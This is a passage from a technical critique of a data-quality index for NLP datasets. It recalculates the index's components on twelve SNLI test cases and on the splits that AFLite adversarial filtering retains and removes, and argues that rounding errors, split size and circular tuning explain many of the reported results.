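| Treat | Dog with a treat | "The cat is not catching a treat." | Contradiction | Removed |
| Tennis | Three men watch a match outdoors | Almost the same sentence, plus "because their brother is playing" | Neutral | Removed |
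| Lollipop | Girl at a lollipop machine | "A funny person in a shirt." | Neutral | Removed |
| Apron | Man smiling at a food stand | "A man smiles." | Entailment | Removed |
| Hat | Girl with a hat, sitting on sand | "The girl is wearing a hat." | Entailment | Removed |
| Tomatoes | People pelting each other with tomatoes | "The people are having a food fight." | Entailment | Retained |
| Jump | Man jumping for a photo | "The man is prepared for his photo." | Entailment | Retained |
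| Podium | Older man speaking at a podium | "A man giving a speech." | Neutral | Retained |
| Camera | Same premise as Jump | "The man has experience in taking photos." | Neutral | Retained |
| Restaurant | Queue at a food stall | People are seated in a nice restaurant, waiting for their orders | Contradiction | Retained |
| Soccer | Player kicking towards the goal | "A player passing the ball in a soccer game." | Contradiction | Retained |

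Some of the removed examples follow common patterns, which may explain why AFLite removed them. The treat hypothesis mentions a cat and contains "not", both common signs of a contradiction in SNLI. The tennis hypothesis copies the premise and adds a reason, a standard way to write a neutral sentence. The retained examples look less formulaic. For example, inferring a food fight from flying tomatoes takes some knowledge of the world, and no single word reveals the label.

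### Scored alone

The cold-start values for four of the components are as follows. The length gap is the difference in words between premise and hypothesis.

| Example | Length gap | Vocabulary (C1) | N-gram frequency (C2) | Sentence similarity (C3) | Premise-hypothesis similarity (C5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treadmill | 3 | 2.19 | 80 | 2.89 | 12.4 |
| Treat | 1 | 0.75 | 32 | 2.91 | 9.8 |
| Tennis | 3 | 2.23 | 49 | 2.87 | 15.1 |
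| Lollipop | 11 | 7.90 | 4.7 × 10^16 | 2.65 | 18.3 |
| Apron | 8 | 0.07 | 6.8 × 10^16 | 2.70 | 16.4 |
| Hat | 16 | 11.43 | 7.1 × 10^16 | 2.68 | 23.0 |
| Tomatoes | 0 | 0.06 | 6.8 × 10^16 | 2.74 | 16.5 |
| Jump | 7 | 5.03 | 4.7 × 10^16 | 2.77 | 15.8 |
| Podium | 2 | 1.48 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 2.82 | 77.4 |
| Camera | 7 | 5.04 | 9.4 × 10^16 | 2.78 | 16.2 |
| Restaurant | 4 | 2.93 | 2.1 × 10^17 | 2.76 | 20.2 |
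| Soccer | 4 | 2.94 | 7.0 × 10^16 | 2.83 | 16.7 |

On the vocabulary component, the tomatoes example scores lowest and the hat example highest, the reverse of AFLite's result for both. This ranking comes from sentence length rather than vocabulary. The component includes the standard deviation of sentence lengths, which for two sentences is the difference in length divided by √2. The hat example pairs a 22-word caption with a six-word hypothesis, so it gets 16/√2 = 11.3 from this part. The two tomato sentences both have seven words, so they get nothing. The apron example also gets nothing for length, but with better reason, since its three-word hypothesis falls outside the acceptable range.

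The fifth component scores the same gap in the opposite direction. For a single example, its matching-length term is 1/(gap + 1), which gives the tomatoes 1.00, the highest possible value, and the hat 0.06. The two components conflict completely over length in this case because the spread of lengths and the gap are the same quantity for a single example.

The number of different words contributes very little to the vocabulary score because, judging by a recalculation from the published figures, it was divided by 101, as if each example were joining 100 others. A dataset of one example requires dividing by 1. The tomatoes example has six different content words and gets 6/101 = 0.06 for them. Dividing by 1 would have given the treat example the lowest score and the tomatoes example the second lowest, and the hat example would still have had the highest.

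#### Dividing by almost nothing

The enormous values for the second component, like the value of about 10^17 reported for MultiNLI, come from dividing by a standard deviation that should be zero. This happens often because most phrases in two short sentences occur exactly once. The paper's tables contain many infinite values, a number of values around 10^16, and some undefined values, usually for adverbs, because the sentences have none.

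The tomatoes example shows where these last values come from. Its ten trigrams each have a relative frequency of 0.1, so their standard deviation should be zero. But a computer cannot store 0.1 exactly in binary, and its average of the ten frequencies is off by about 10^−17. Dividing by this rounding error gives 6.8359 × 10^16, exactly the published value. The apron example also has ten trigrams and the same value, even though AFLite removed one example and retained the other.

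The podium example has eight trigrams, and a computer can store one eighth exactly, so its standard deviation is exactly zero and its trigram term is infinite. The published totals add up only if infinite terms are counted as zero. The podium example therefore receives zero points for its perfectly even trigrams, while the tomatoes example receives 68 quadrillion for the same property.

This component still carries some information. Only the treadmill, treat and tennis examples do not get huge values, because in each the hypothesis repeats at least three consecutive words of the premise. AFLite removed all three examples. Counting shared words, as the fifth component already does, would detect the same thing without the arithmetic problem.

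#### Substituted values

Several terms make no sense for a single example, so Mishra and colleagues replace them with something they can calculate. Some of the replacements change what the component measures.

The third component is meant to reflect how an example relates to the rest of the dataset. At cold start there are no other examples, so the component equals 2 plus the similarity between the example's own premise and hypothesis. The treat, treadmill and tennis examples, whose hypotheses are closest to being copies of their premises, have the highest values.

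The sixth component indicates to the writer whether the hypothesis gives away the label. At cold start it equals the second component plus the matching-length term, so it contains no comparison between labels. The seventh, which measures similarity between the training and test sets, is zero for every writer.

The fifth component has enough material to work with, since every example has a premise and a hypothesis. But its totals go wrong in another way. For eleven of the twelve examples, the published total equals the sum of the published terms only if word similarity enters as a plain sum. The formula calls for its reciprocal, because high word similarity is supposed to be a fault. This is one reason why the hat example comes second on this component: 9.8 of its 23.0 points come from having words that resemble each other. (The twelfth example, the lollipop, has a total exactly 10 below the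 sum of its terms, which is probably a slip.)

The term for target similarity is also very unstable. The printed formula adds 1 to the denominator to prevent division by a tiny number, but the cold-start values fit a calculation without the 1. The apron example has a premise-hypothesis similarity of 0.6982, so with a target of 0.5 the term is 1/0.1982 = 5.0. With a target of 0.7 it is 557.7, more than ten times the value of any other example, because the similarity is almost exactly on target.

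Mishra and colleagues found that no single set of frequency limits for parts of speech worked for all twelve examples. They conclude that somebody has to reset the limits at cold start to suit the language of each example. This seems to defeat the purpose, since scores calculated with different limits are not comparable.

### Added to a hundred examples

For the before-and-after test, Mishra and colleagues randomly drew 100 of the SNLI test examples that AFLite retains, and added each of the twelve cases in turn.

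| Component | Before | After, lowest to highest | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 12.02 | 11.90 to 12.01 | Falls for all twelve |
| N-gram frequency | 5,927 | 5,893 to 6,028 | Falls for three removed cases, rises for the rest |
| Sentence similarity | 212.6 | 214.0 to 215.2 | Rises for all twelve |
| Word similarity within an example | 0.00658 | 0.00610 to 0.00654 | Falls for all twelve |
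| Premise-hypothesis similarity | 4.002 | 3.982 to 4.016 | Rises for three removed cases and one retained |
| N-gram frequency per label | 228.4 | 196.1 to 213.9 | Falls for all twelve |
| Train-test similarity | 0.00305 | 0.00187 to 0.00217 | Falls for all twelve |

Five of the seven components move in the same direction whichever example is added, so their direction can't be used to distinguish a good example from a bad one. The third component, for example, is proportional to the number of sentences, which goes from 200 to 202. The vocabulary ratio falls unless the new example adds at least six new words, because the first 100 examples contributed an average of 5.82 each. Only the soccer example, with seven new words, raises it.

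The sixth component should matter most to a writer because it concerns clues to the label. Adding one example lowers it by 6% to 14%, a large drop for one example among 101. The size of the drop has no visible relation to whether AFLite removed the example. After the addition, the component averages 201.2 for removed examples and 200.8 for retained ones. The hat example, which AFLite removed, causes the smallest drop.

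Much of the drop is probably unrelated to the added examples. The formula counts frequencies separately for each label, so a new contradiction should leave the figures for entailment unchanged. This holds for words, bigrams and trigrams, but the published figures for nouns, verbs and adjectives change under all three labels every time, and those for adverbs often change under labels that the new example does not have. Adding the treadmill contradiction supposedly raises one adverb figure for entailment from 18.5 to 3.6 × 10^16. Either the 100 background examples differed between runs or the part-of-speech tagger behaved inconsistently.

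The seventh component falls by 29% to 39% at the lowest similarity target, and by more at the higher ones. These drops are also hard to believe. The component depends on the closest training example to each test example, and a new training example can change that only for the test examples it resembles most. Twelve unrelated sentences should not each shift the whole component by about a third. Mishra and colleagues used random samples for this calculation, and a change of sample between the two measurements would explain the drops.

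Arunkumar and colleagues later reported that once a dataset holds at least 50 examples, accepting another 50 changes its component values by less than 5%. One example out of 101 should then have a far smaller effect than the 2020 tables show. They may have corrected the calculation by then or used different thresholds.

The second component agrees with AFLite most often, in nine of the twelve cases. It rises for all six retained examples and falls for three of the six removed ones. However, every example adds the same 42 points through the term for whole sentences. Without those points, the jump and camera examples would also lower the component, and the agreement would drop to seven. The published results for the treadmill and treat examples are also nearly identical at all eight levels of text, which can't be right for two such different examples, so at least one row is probably a copying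 error.

#### The same example in different company

Word overlap makes it easier to see how the existing examples affect a new one's score. This term is an average over the dataset, so adding an example with value x to n examples with mean m changes it by

(x − m) / (n + 1)

Whether adding an example improves a dataset's mean score depends on the examples already in it. The lollipop example scores 13.0, the second-best value among the twelve test cases, yet adding it to the 100 background examples, whose mean is 19.27, lowers that mean by 0.06. If the dataset instead consisted of the ten other test cases that share at least one word between premise and hypothesis, its mean would be 5.3, and adding the lollipop example would raise it by 0.70.

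An example's score should depend to some extent on the examples already in the dataset. The first contradiction example containing "nobody" does no harm, but the hundredth probably does. Here, though, the verdict changes because of an average that the writer cannot see, even though no writing habit has become more common. A careful writer who joins a project with a very good dataset would see one example after another rated as harmful.

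The effect of a new example also depends on how many examples the dataset already has. The same deviation from the mean would change the average about 5,400 times less in a dataset of SNLI's size than in a dataset of 100. Colour boundaries that suit a new project would therefore show hardly any variation between examples once the dataset has grown. Mishra and colleagues recommend scaling the thresholds in proportion to the dataset's size. They also advise leaving out the terms for sentences, bigrams and trigrams until the dataset is large enough for their frequencies to vary.

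### Ten out of twelve

Mishra and colleagues report that the colours are correct for ten of the twelve examples on average, but they do not say what counts as correct when a circle is yellow. They acknowledge that adding the examples does not significantly change most terms and components, and name word overlap and word similarity as the exceptions. Yet the published before-and-after totals for the fifth component leave out both of these terms, since 4.002 is the sum of the other four terms.

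The paper gives colour boundaries for two versions of each measure. Overlap is the number of words in the text divided by the number of shared words, so a high value is good. Word similarity is a sum, and a low value is good. All eight boundaries match averages of the test cases to four decimal places. For each measure, red begins at the mean of the six removed examples and green at the mean of the six retained ones.

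Mishra and colleagues therefore fitted the boundaries and tested them on the same examples. Even a useless measure would tend to look somewhat successful when tested this way. Applying the boundaries to the published scores gives the following counts, which do not appear in the paper.

| Measure | Mean, removed | Mean, retained | Expected colour (of 12) | Expected colour or yellow (of 12) | Correct side of the midpoint (of 12) |
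|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length / shared words | 3.94 | 9.83 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Combined length / shared words | 5.53 | 17.19 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Word similarity, all words | 10.43 | 8.80 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Word similarity, without function words | 6.82 | 5.25 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

If correct means red for a removed example and green for a retained one, the counts are 5, 5, 6 and 6 out of twelve. The figure of ten appears only once, and only if yellow counts as correct for both groups. By that standard, a system that coloured everything yellow would score twelve. If the yellow zone is split at its midpoint so that every example is either red or green, the counts are 6, 6, 7 and 6, compared with an average of six from tossing a coin.

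The reported average may include the colours of other components, for which the paper publishes no boundaries. But the paper reports that those components hardly differ between the two groups, so they probably wouldn't do much better.

#### One example carries the overlap result

The retained examples have a much better mean overlap score almost entirely because of the podium example. Its premise and hypothesis share no content words, so computing the score would mean dividing by zero. The published values, 40 and 70, are consistent with replacing the zero with 0.1. Replacing it with 0.5 would have given 8 and 14.

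Without the podium example, the retained cases average 3.80 on the simpler overlap measure, slightly worse than the removed cases at 3.94. On the measure that uses the combined length, the retained cases still score slightly better, 6.63 against 5.53. The podium example is also the only one of the twelve that raises the overlap term when added to the 100 background examples. The background examples average 19.27, which is higher than the score of any test case with a shared word, so their high mean probably comes from other examples with no overlap, scored in the same way as the podium example.

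#### Measuring the caption

Both measures also seem to depend heavily on the premise, which the writer of the hypothesis did not write. The simpler overlap measure is supposed to use the length of the hypothesis, but in eleven of the twelve cases the numbers fit the length of the premise instead. The hat hypothesis has three content words and shares two of them with the premise, so its score should be 1.5. The published score is 5.5, which is the premise's eleven content words divided by two.

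Word similarity has the same kind of problem. The formula adds one similarity per hypothesis word, and a similarity normally cannot exceed 1. The apron hypothesis has two content words, so its sum should be at most 2, but the published sum is 6.03. For all twelve examples, the sum without function words is between 0.79 and 0.97 times the number of content words in the premise, so it is roughly a count of those words. The jump and camera examples have different hypotheses but share a premise, and their sums are identical to four decimals.

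If so, the colours would give writers strange incentives. A writer with a red circle for word similarity could turn it green by asking for a shorter caption, which the interface allows, without writing a better hypothesis. The shorter caption would tend to worsen the overlap score.

#### More favourable and larger tests

Averaging the components might still work better than using any one alone. Ranking the twelve cases on each cold-start component and averaging the ranks, roughly as VAIDA does with percentiles, puts five retained examples and the hat in the top half, which agrees with AFLite on ten of the twelve cases. But the result is fragile. The average counts the second component twice, because the sixth is nearly a copy of it at cold start, and it ranks some examples by the size of a rounding error. Correcting the apparent 10-point mistake in the lollipop's total is enough to move that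 example into the top half and reduce the agreement to eight cases.

Twelve examples are in any case too few to settle the matter. In their workshop paper, Mishra and colleagues ran a larger test on SNLI, with hand-tuned minimum values for word overlap, word similarity and sentence length. Their verdicts on single examples differed from AFLite's for 47.26% of those retained and 24.51% of those removed. They present these disagreements as AFLite's mistakes, although they had treated agreement with AFLite on the twelve examples as proof that the index works. Either reading could be defended, but it's hard to hold both without independent evidence of which examples are good.

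#### A top score for a doubtful label

The podium example, which gets the best overlap scores by far, also has a questionable label. In the premise, an older gentleman is speaking at a podium, and the hypothesis is that a man is giving a speech. SNLI labels the pair neutral, but many people would choose entailment because they would say that speaking at a podium is giving a speech. One could defend the neutral label, since the man might be introducing another speaker or testing the microphone.

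A doubtful label would also help to explain why AFLite kept the example, because classifiers that learn the usual meaning of such sentences would keep predicting a different label from the recorded one. The index can't detect a doubtful label. At cold start, the recorded label determines only which of three slots in the sixth component holds the value, and the total is the same for any slot. Replacing all twelve labels with wrong ones would therefore not change any of the cold-start scores.

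## The index compared with adversarial filtering

Mishra and colleagues judged the twelve test cases by whether AFLite had kept or removed each example. They used the same standard in their main evaluation, calculating the index separately for the examples AFLite kept and those it removed. Interpreting that comparison requires knowing what AFLite selects for.

### How AFLite works

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, for a dataset of fill-in-the-blank questions with two possible answers. AFLite removes an example if simple classifiers trained on other examples nearly always predict its label. Such a label probably follows from some regularity that many examples share, and no one has to identify the regularity to remove the example.

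Le Bras and colleagues ran it on SNLI as follows:

1. Train a language model, RoBERTa, on a random 10% of the dataset, then set that 10% aside.
2. Use the trained model to convert every remaining example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings stay fixed from here on.
3. Divide the examples at random into a training part of 50,000 and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted embedding values, on the training part and record its predictions for the held-out part. Do this 64 times with different random divisions.
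4. Calculate each example's predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that match its label.
5. Remove the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 0.75.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until fewer than 10,000 examples reach 0.75, or until the dataset shrinks to a preset size.

In the first pass, about 495,000 examples remain, and each is held out in about 58 of the 64 rounds. An example therefore becomes a candidate for removal if about 44 of its 58 predictions are correct.

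Le Bras and colleagues justify the procedure with a quantity they call representation bias, the average accuracy that such classifiers reach on held-out examples. This average is a sum of contributions from individual examples, so removing the most predictable ones is a sensible way to lower it. The result may not be the best subset, because each removal changes the scores of the remaining examples and there are too many subsets to check them all. Repetition seems to help, since RoBERTa's accuracy on the remaining examples was 62.6% after the full procedure, compared with 72.1% when they removed the most predictable examples in one pass with a single model.

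Like the index, AFLite scores each example relative to the rest of the dataset. Once it has removed most contradictions containing "nobody", its classifiers have fewer examples from which to learn that the word predicts contradiction, so it may keep the last few. A retained example can therefore contain a familiar artifact that has become rare enough to be harmless.

AFLite can also detect patterns that word counts don't reveal. In one WinoGrande question, a monkey loves playing with balls and ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. The answer is balls, because the positive word goes with the thing the monkey likes. If "exciting" becomes "dull", the answer is blocks. Neither word favors an answer by itself, but many questions share this structure. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that filtering on associations between words and answers reduced the separation between the two answers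 only from 2.53 to 2.42 on a statistical measure of distance, while AFLite reduced it to 0.12. However, they measured the separation on the same embeddings that AFLite uses, which gave AFLite an advantage.

### What filtering did to SNLI

The main published result is a drop in accuracy on the filtered version of SNLI. Le Bras and colleagues compared models trained and tested on the full dataset with models trained and tested on the filtered one. To control for size, they also trained models on a random subset as large as the filtered training set. The figures are accuracies in percent.

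| | Full SNLI | Random subset of 92,000 | AFLite subset of 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| Word-label associations only | 54.5 | 52.0 | 41.9 |
| Humans | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa was among the strongest models of its time, and the 30-point drop made AFLite well known. The control rules out the smaller training set as the main cause. The second and third rows are more informative about artifacts because the models in them can use only clues in the hypothesis or in single words. Those models lost much of their advantage.

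Human accuracy also fell by about ten points. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove some examples that are simply easy. The drop may also occur because the filter keeps examples with doubtful labels, such as the podium example.

### What else the filter keeps

Phang, Chen and colleagues tested the second possibility in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They ran AFLite on the validation sets of four datasets, using embeddings from 18 models. In their version, the classifiers learned only from training examples, and the filter then removed predictable validation examples. With most of the models, the first pass removed more than half of the validation examples.

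For SNLI and MultiNLI, Phang and colleagues compared the filtering results with the five labels that annotators had given each validation example. Annotators had agreed strongly on the examples removed in the first pass and less on those retained. Agreement on the retained examples was even lower when a stronger model supplied the embeddings. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the low-agreement examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. They also found that the choice of embedding model affected which models ranked highest on the filtered data.

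*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (2022) describes AFPLite, a method for finding wrong labels. Like AFLite, it trains linear classifiers on RoBERTa embeddings, but it assumes that examples with flipped labels will be hard for them to classify. The paper calls this the "exact opposite" of AFLite's reasoning. If both assumptions are right, AFLite keeps mislabeled examples when it removes the easy ones that contain artifacts.

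One experiment seems to show that AFLite removes mislabeled examples. Le Bras and colleagues created artificial data with planted clues and flipped some of the labels, and AFLite removed most of the flipped examples. But they had flipped labels only on examples that contained a planted clue. If the clue matched the recorded label, the classifiers could predict that label even though it was wrong. Wrong labels in ordinary text usually have no such clue.

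The split that adversarial filtering retains therefore contains examples whose recorded labels are hard to predict from one model's embeddings. Some labels are hard to predict because the example requires real inference, and others because the label is wrong.

### The seven components on the two splits

Mishra and colleagues used 20,000 SNLI examples, of which AFLite retained 3,248 and removed 16,752. They expected every component of the index to be higher for the retained split. The last column shows whether they compared samples of equal size.

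| Component | Retained | Removed | Equal samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (C1) | 7.66 | 6.16 | No |
| N-gram frequency (C2) | 8,668 | 6,636 | No |
| Sentence similarity (C3), highest threshold | 14.3 | 16.7 | Yes |
| Word similarity within an example (C4) | 0.000372 | 0.000062 | No |
| Premise-hypothesis similarity (C5), target 0.5 | 24.6 | 24.1 | No |
| N-gram frequency per label (C6) | 556.7 | 320.3 | No |
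| Train-test similarity (C7), target 0.2 | 0.0031 | 0.0029 | Yes |

Six of the seven components are higher for the retained split, but this is weaker evidence of agreement with AFLite than it appears. Every clearly higher value comes from comparing a small collection with one about five times as large. Mishra and colleagues drew equal samples only for C3 and C7, to save computing time, and there the retained split is lower on one component and barely higher on the other.

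The two splits also nearly tie on C5. Over 90% of the gap comes from the word-overlap term, which is 20.35 for the retained split and 19.93 for the removed one. An example with no shared words can score about 70 on this term, judging by the podium example, while most others score far less. A difference of less than one percentage point in the share of such examples would be enough to explain the gap.

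In the workshop paper, Mishra and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more datasets. These are the split sizes, with a count of the components that favor each split:

| Dataset | Examples retained | Examples removed | Higher for retained | Higher for removed | Tied or not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,248 | 16,752 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Story Cloze | 5,136 | 1,600 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
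| MultiNLI | 18,330 | 1,000 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 21,716 | 2,000 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Some of these results rest on very doubtful numbers. C6 favors the removed split on MultiNLI and ties on Story Cloze because of values around 10^17, which probably come from rounding errors. C1 favors the retained split on MultiNLI because its sentence lengths supposedly have a standard deviation of 105 words, compared with 14 for the removed split. If the true figure were also about 14, C1 would favor the removed split instead.

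The numbers of examples removed from Story Cloze, MultiNLI and SQuAD 2.0 are also suspiciously round. AFLite normally stops when too few examples reach the threshold, which rarely happens after exactly 1,000, 1,600 or 2,000 removals. Mishra and colleagues may have stopped it after a set number of removals, in which case the retained splits could still contain many predictable examples.

When Mishra and colleagues also counted the smaller sub-components, the retained split scored better than the removed split most often on SNLI, followed by Story Cloze, MultiNLI and SQuAD 2.0. They attribute this order to the number of artifacts in each dataset. Relative split size could also explain it, since SNLI is the only dataset where the retained split is smaller than the removed one, and Story Cloze has the next lowest ratio of retained to removed examples.

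### Disagreement on single examples

Mishra and colleagues also ran their larger test of single examples, which sets minimum values for overlap, similarity and length, on all four datasets. Examples that AFLite retained should pass, and those it removed should fail. The first two columns of figures show how often retained examples failed and how often removed examples passed. The last column gives the pass rate for retained examples, which can be compared directly with the second column.

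| Dataset | Retained examples that fail | Removed examples that pass | Retained examples that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 47.26% | 24.51% | 52.74% |
| MultiNLI | 28.60% | 27.30% | 71.40% |
| Story Cloze | 27.36% | 15.00% | 72.64% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.47% | 50.15% | 49.53% |

On SQuAD 2.0, examples that AFLite removed are as likely to pass the index as those it retained, so the index's verdicts are unrelated to AFLite's. On the other three datasets, retained examples pass much more often, so the two methods agree to some extent, though tuning may explain part of the agreement. Mishra and colleagues chose the index's minimum values by hand in what they call a supervised manner. If AFLite's decisions were the supervision, they tuned the index to agree with AFLite.

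The rates also don't show how different the two selections would be. At these rates, about 1,700 of the SNLI examples that AFLite retains and 4,100 of those it removes would pass. If a dataset builder kept every passing example, 71% of the resulting collection would be examples that AFLite rejects.

### Which method is wrong?

When the index and AFLite disagree, Mishra and colleagues blame AFLite, whether the disagreement is about a component or a single example. If the retained split scores higher, they count the result as a pass for AFLite and as evidence that the index works. If it scores the same or lower, they count the result as a failure of AFLite, so no result could count against the index.

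The opposite reading is at least as plausible for several of the failures they list:

- **Sentence length.** The two splits have similar distributions of sentence length, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that AFLite overlooks length as an artifact. But the artifact in SNLI is that length differs between labels. The vocabulary component measures the spread of all lengths together, which could stay the same even if AFLite removed every example whose length reveals its label.
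- **Sentence similarity.** C3 falls when some sentences are much more isolated than others. Removing formulaic examples could easily leave a more uneven collection, so a filter that works well might lower this component.
- **Train-test similarity.** AFLite never compares a training set with a test set, and a hypothesis can reveal its label whether or not a similar one appears in the other set. There was little reason to expect a large difference.
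- **Neutral examples.** For most levels of text, neutral examples fail the check for overly frequent words and phrases. Mishra and colleagues suspect that AFLite filters them poorly.

AFLite retained 22% of neutral examples, compared with 16% of entailments and 10% of contradictions. Mishra and colleagues infer that contradictions contain more artifacts, which fits the earlier findings about words like "nobody". Low annotator agreement may also contribute to the difference, because annotators agree least about neutral labels, and Phang and colleagues found that AFLite tends to retain examples with low agreement.

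Some evidence also suggests that AFLite misses artifacts. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the paper's own filter on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions about common misconceptions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The paper's filter uses six surface features of the answers, including length and the number of negations. A classifier restricted to those features scored 0.715 at separating correct from incorrect answers on all 790 pairs, where 0.5 is chance. When each filter had reduced the dataset to 476 pairs, the classifier scored 0.603 after AFLite and 0.528 after the paper's filter.

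This comparison of two equal-sized filtered sets shows that AFLite can leave simple clues behind. It doesn't show that the six-feature filter is better overall, because Namjoo and colleagues built that filter to lower the score they used to compare the two. The evaluation of the index has a similar problem.

#### Why the test cannot settle it

When the index and AFLite disagree about whether an example contains an artifact, at least one of them is wrong, but the test provides no other evidence to show which. Adding examples or datasets would only produce more such disagreements. Agreement would not show that both are right, since both methods might favor rare wording or mislabeled examples.

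A third criterion must be something that neither method calculates. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, came closer to using such a criterion. They used AFLite to split a dataset of inferences that physicians wrote from clinical notes into an easy and a difficult part, then compared a separate hypothesis-only classifier with the majority-class baseline on each part.

On the test set, this classifier scored 0.65 on the easy part and 0.40 on the difficult part, compared with 0.35 and 0.37 for the majority-class baseline. Most of the advantage from reading only the hypothesis therefore disappeared on the difficult part. The check tests the right thing, whether the label can still be guessed from the hypothesis, but it isn't fully independent because AFLite and the classifier used the same type of word embedding.

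Neutral is the most common label in Mishra and colleagues' retained split, at 44% of examples. If the filtered SNLI of Le Bras and colleagues has a similar mix, the hypothesis-only accuracy of 48.5% would be only slightly better than always answering neutral, which would be right about 44% of the time.

The two splits can also be judged by how well models trained on them do on different data. Le Bras and colleagues used HANS, a test set where shortcuts such as word overlap lead to wrong answers. On its non-entailment examples with high word overlap, a model trained on 182,000 retained examples scored 94.1%, compared with 56.6% for a model trained on a random subset of the same size. But the model trained on the random subset did slightly better on questions that require world knowledge. Mishra and colleagues retrained models on SNLI examples they had altered, but that experiment does not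 compare these two splits.

A third option is to plant the artifacts. Le Bras and colleagues created artificial data in which separating two classes required a curved boundary, then planted clues that let a linear classifier label most examples correctly. On one version, filtering reduced the linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, close to chance, while the accuracy of a classifier able to learn the curve fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. Someone could test the index the same way by inserting a label-specific word into some examples and checking whether their scores fall.

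### How much is due to split size

Even without a third criterion, one can check whether the reported differences come from the text or only from the number of examples. The adjusted figures below are recalculated from the published values and do not appear in the papers.

#### Vocabulary

The retained SNLI split has 1.90 distinct words per example and the removed split has 0.64. This difference accounts for 84% of the gap in C1. Multiplying by the number of examples gives about 6,170 distinct words in the retained split and 10,750 in the removed one. The removed split has more distinct words in total but far fewer per example, as one would expect, because it is larger and this ratio falls as a dataset grows.

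The same thing happens in all four datasets, whichever split AFLite retained:

| Dataset | Smaller split | Words per example, smaller | Words per example, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Retained | 1.90 | 0.64 |
| MultiNLI | Removed | 7.41 | 1.62 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Removed | 11.16 | 1.77 |
| Story Cloze | Removed | 4.77 | 3.30 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of distinct words in English text grows with about the 0.4th to 0.6th power of the text's length. By this rule, a random sample of 3,248 removed SNLI examples would contain about 4,000 to 5,600 distinct words, or 1.2 to 1.7 per example. The retained split would still score higher on C1, so it probably does have a richer vocabulary, but the gap would shrink from 1.5 to between 0.4 and 0.9. On MultiNLI, size alone could explain the whole gap in distinct words per example.

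#### The fourth component and a term of the fifth

The fourth term of C5 is the standard deviation of premise-hypothesis similarity divided by the number of examples, so multiplying the term by that number recovers the standard deviation. The table also compares the C4 values with the split sizes.

| Dataset | Retained size / removed size | Retained C4 / removed C4 | Similarity spread, retained | Similarity spread, removed |
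|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.19 | 6.0 | 0.208 | 0.213 |
| MultiNLI | 18.3 | 17.9 | 0.203 | 0.209 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 0.159 | 0.149 |
| Story Cloze | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.164 | 0.156 |

On SNLI, the published term is five times as high for the retained split as for the removed split, but the recovered spread is about 2% higher for the removed split, a difference small enough to be chance. The order also reverses on SQuAD 2.0 and Story Cloze, and only MultiNLI keeps its published order.

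C4 also seems to reflect size. On SNLI, the removed split is 5.2 times as large as the retained split, and its C4 value is one sixth of the retained split's. Multiplying each value by the number of examples in its split gives 1.21 for the retained split and 1.04 for the removed one, a difference of only about 16%. The values would fit a calculation that left out the formula's numerator, which is meant to cancel the effect of size.

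On the other three datasets, C4 is almost exactly proportional to the size of the split. No single formula could produce both patterns, so Mishra and colleagues must have calculated or recorded the values differently for SNLI. Both patterns happen to favor the retained split, which makes C4 appear consistently successful.

#### Repeated words and phrases

C2 and C6 both contain a factor that is high when words or phrases occur about equally often. As calculated, it equals the number of different items divided by the standard deviation of their counts. With five times as much text, common words occur about five times as often, but the vocabulary grows much less, so the factor falls. By the same rule of thumb, size alone would make the word-level factor 1.2 to 1.9 times as high for the retained SNLI split, compared with the published ratio of 2.3.

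For whole sentences, size has the opposite effect. Most hypotheses occur only once however many there are, so the number of different items grows much faster than the spread in their counts. In C2, the sentence factor is 9,071 for the retained split and 14,537 for the removed one. Mishra and colleagues noticed that this was not what they expected and recalculated the factor without dividing by size, which gave 3.07 and 1.27. Their published total uses the recalculated values. The change is defensible, but they made it only for sentences and only after seeing the result.

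The problem is more serious in C6, which compares labels and should therefore matter most. The published SNLI totals, 556.7 for the retained split and 320.3 for the removed one, leave out the within-label frequency terms for sentences, bigrams and trigrams, and match the remaining terms to within rounding. Including all eight levels, as the formula requires, raises the totals to about 40,100 and 102,700, which puts the retained split far behind on C6. The SQuAD 2.0 totals do include all eight levels.

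The larger figure is no more trustworthy, because it also depends on size. The published repetition rates make it possible to take out the number of different hypotheses from the sentence-level factor:

| Label | Published, retained | Published, removed | Without size, retained | Without size, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 8,829 | 21,655 | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| Neutral | 7,468 | 31,616 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
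| Contradiction | 4,933 | 29,145 | 7.1 | about 5 |

In the published figures, the removed split scores higher than the retained split for every label. Without the size multiplier, it scores higher only for neutral. The contradiction score without the multiplier is an estimate, because the published repetition rates for removed contradictions seem to be copied from those for neutral. Split size may also distort the results for bigrams and trigrams. Mishra and colleagues cite these as artifacts that AFLite fails to handle, but a larger split can score higher on them because it contains more different phrases.

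#### What a size-matched test would need

A simple first step would be to divide the same 20,000 SNLI examples into groups of 3,248 and 16,752 at random instead of with AFLite. Any consistent difference between the groups would be due to size. Repeating the split a few hundred times would show how large a difference size and chance alone produce in each component.

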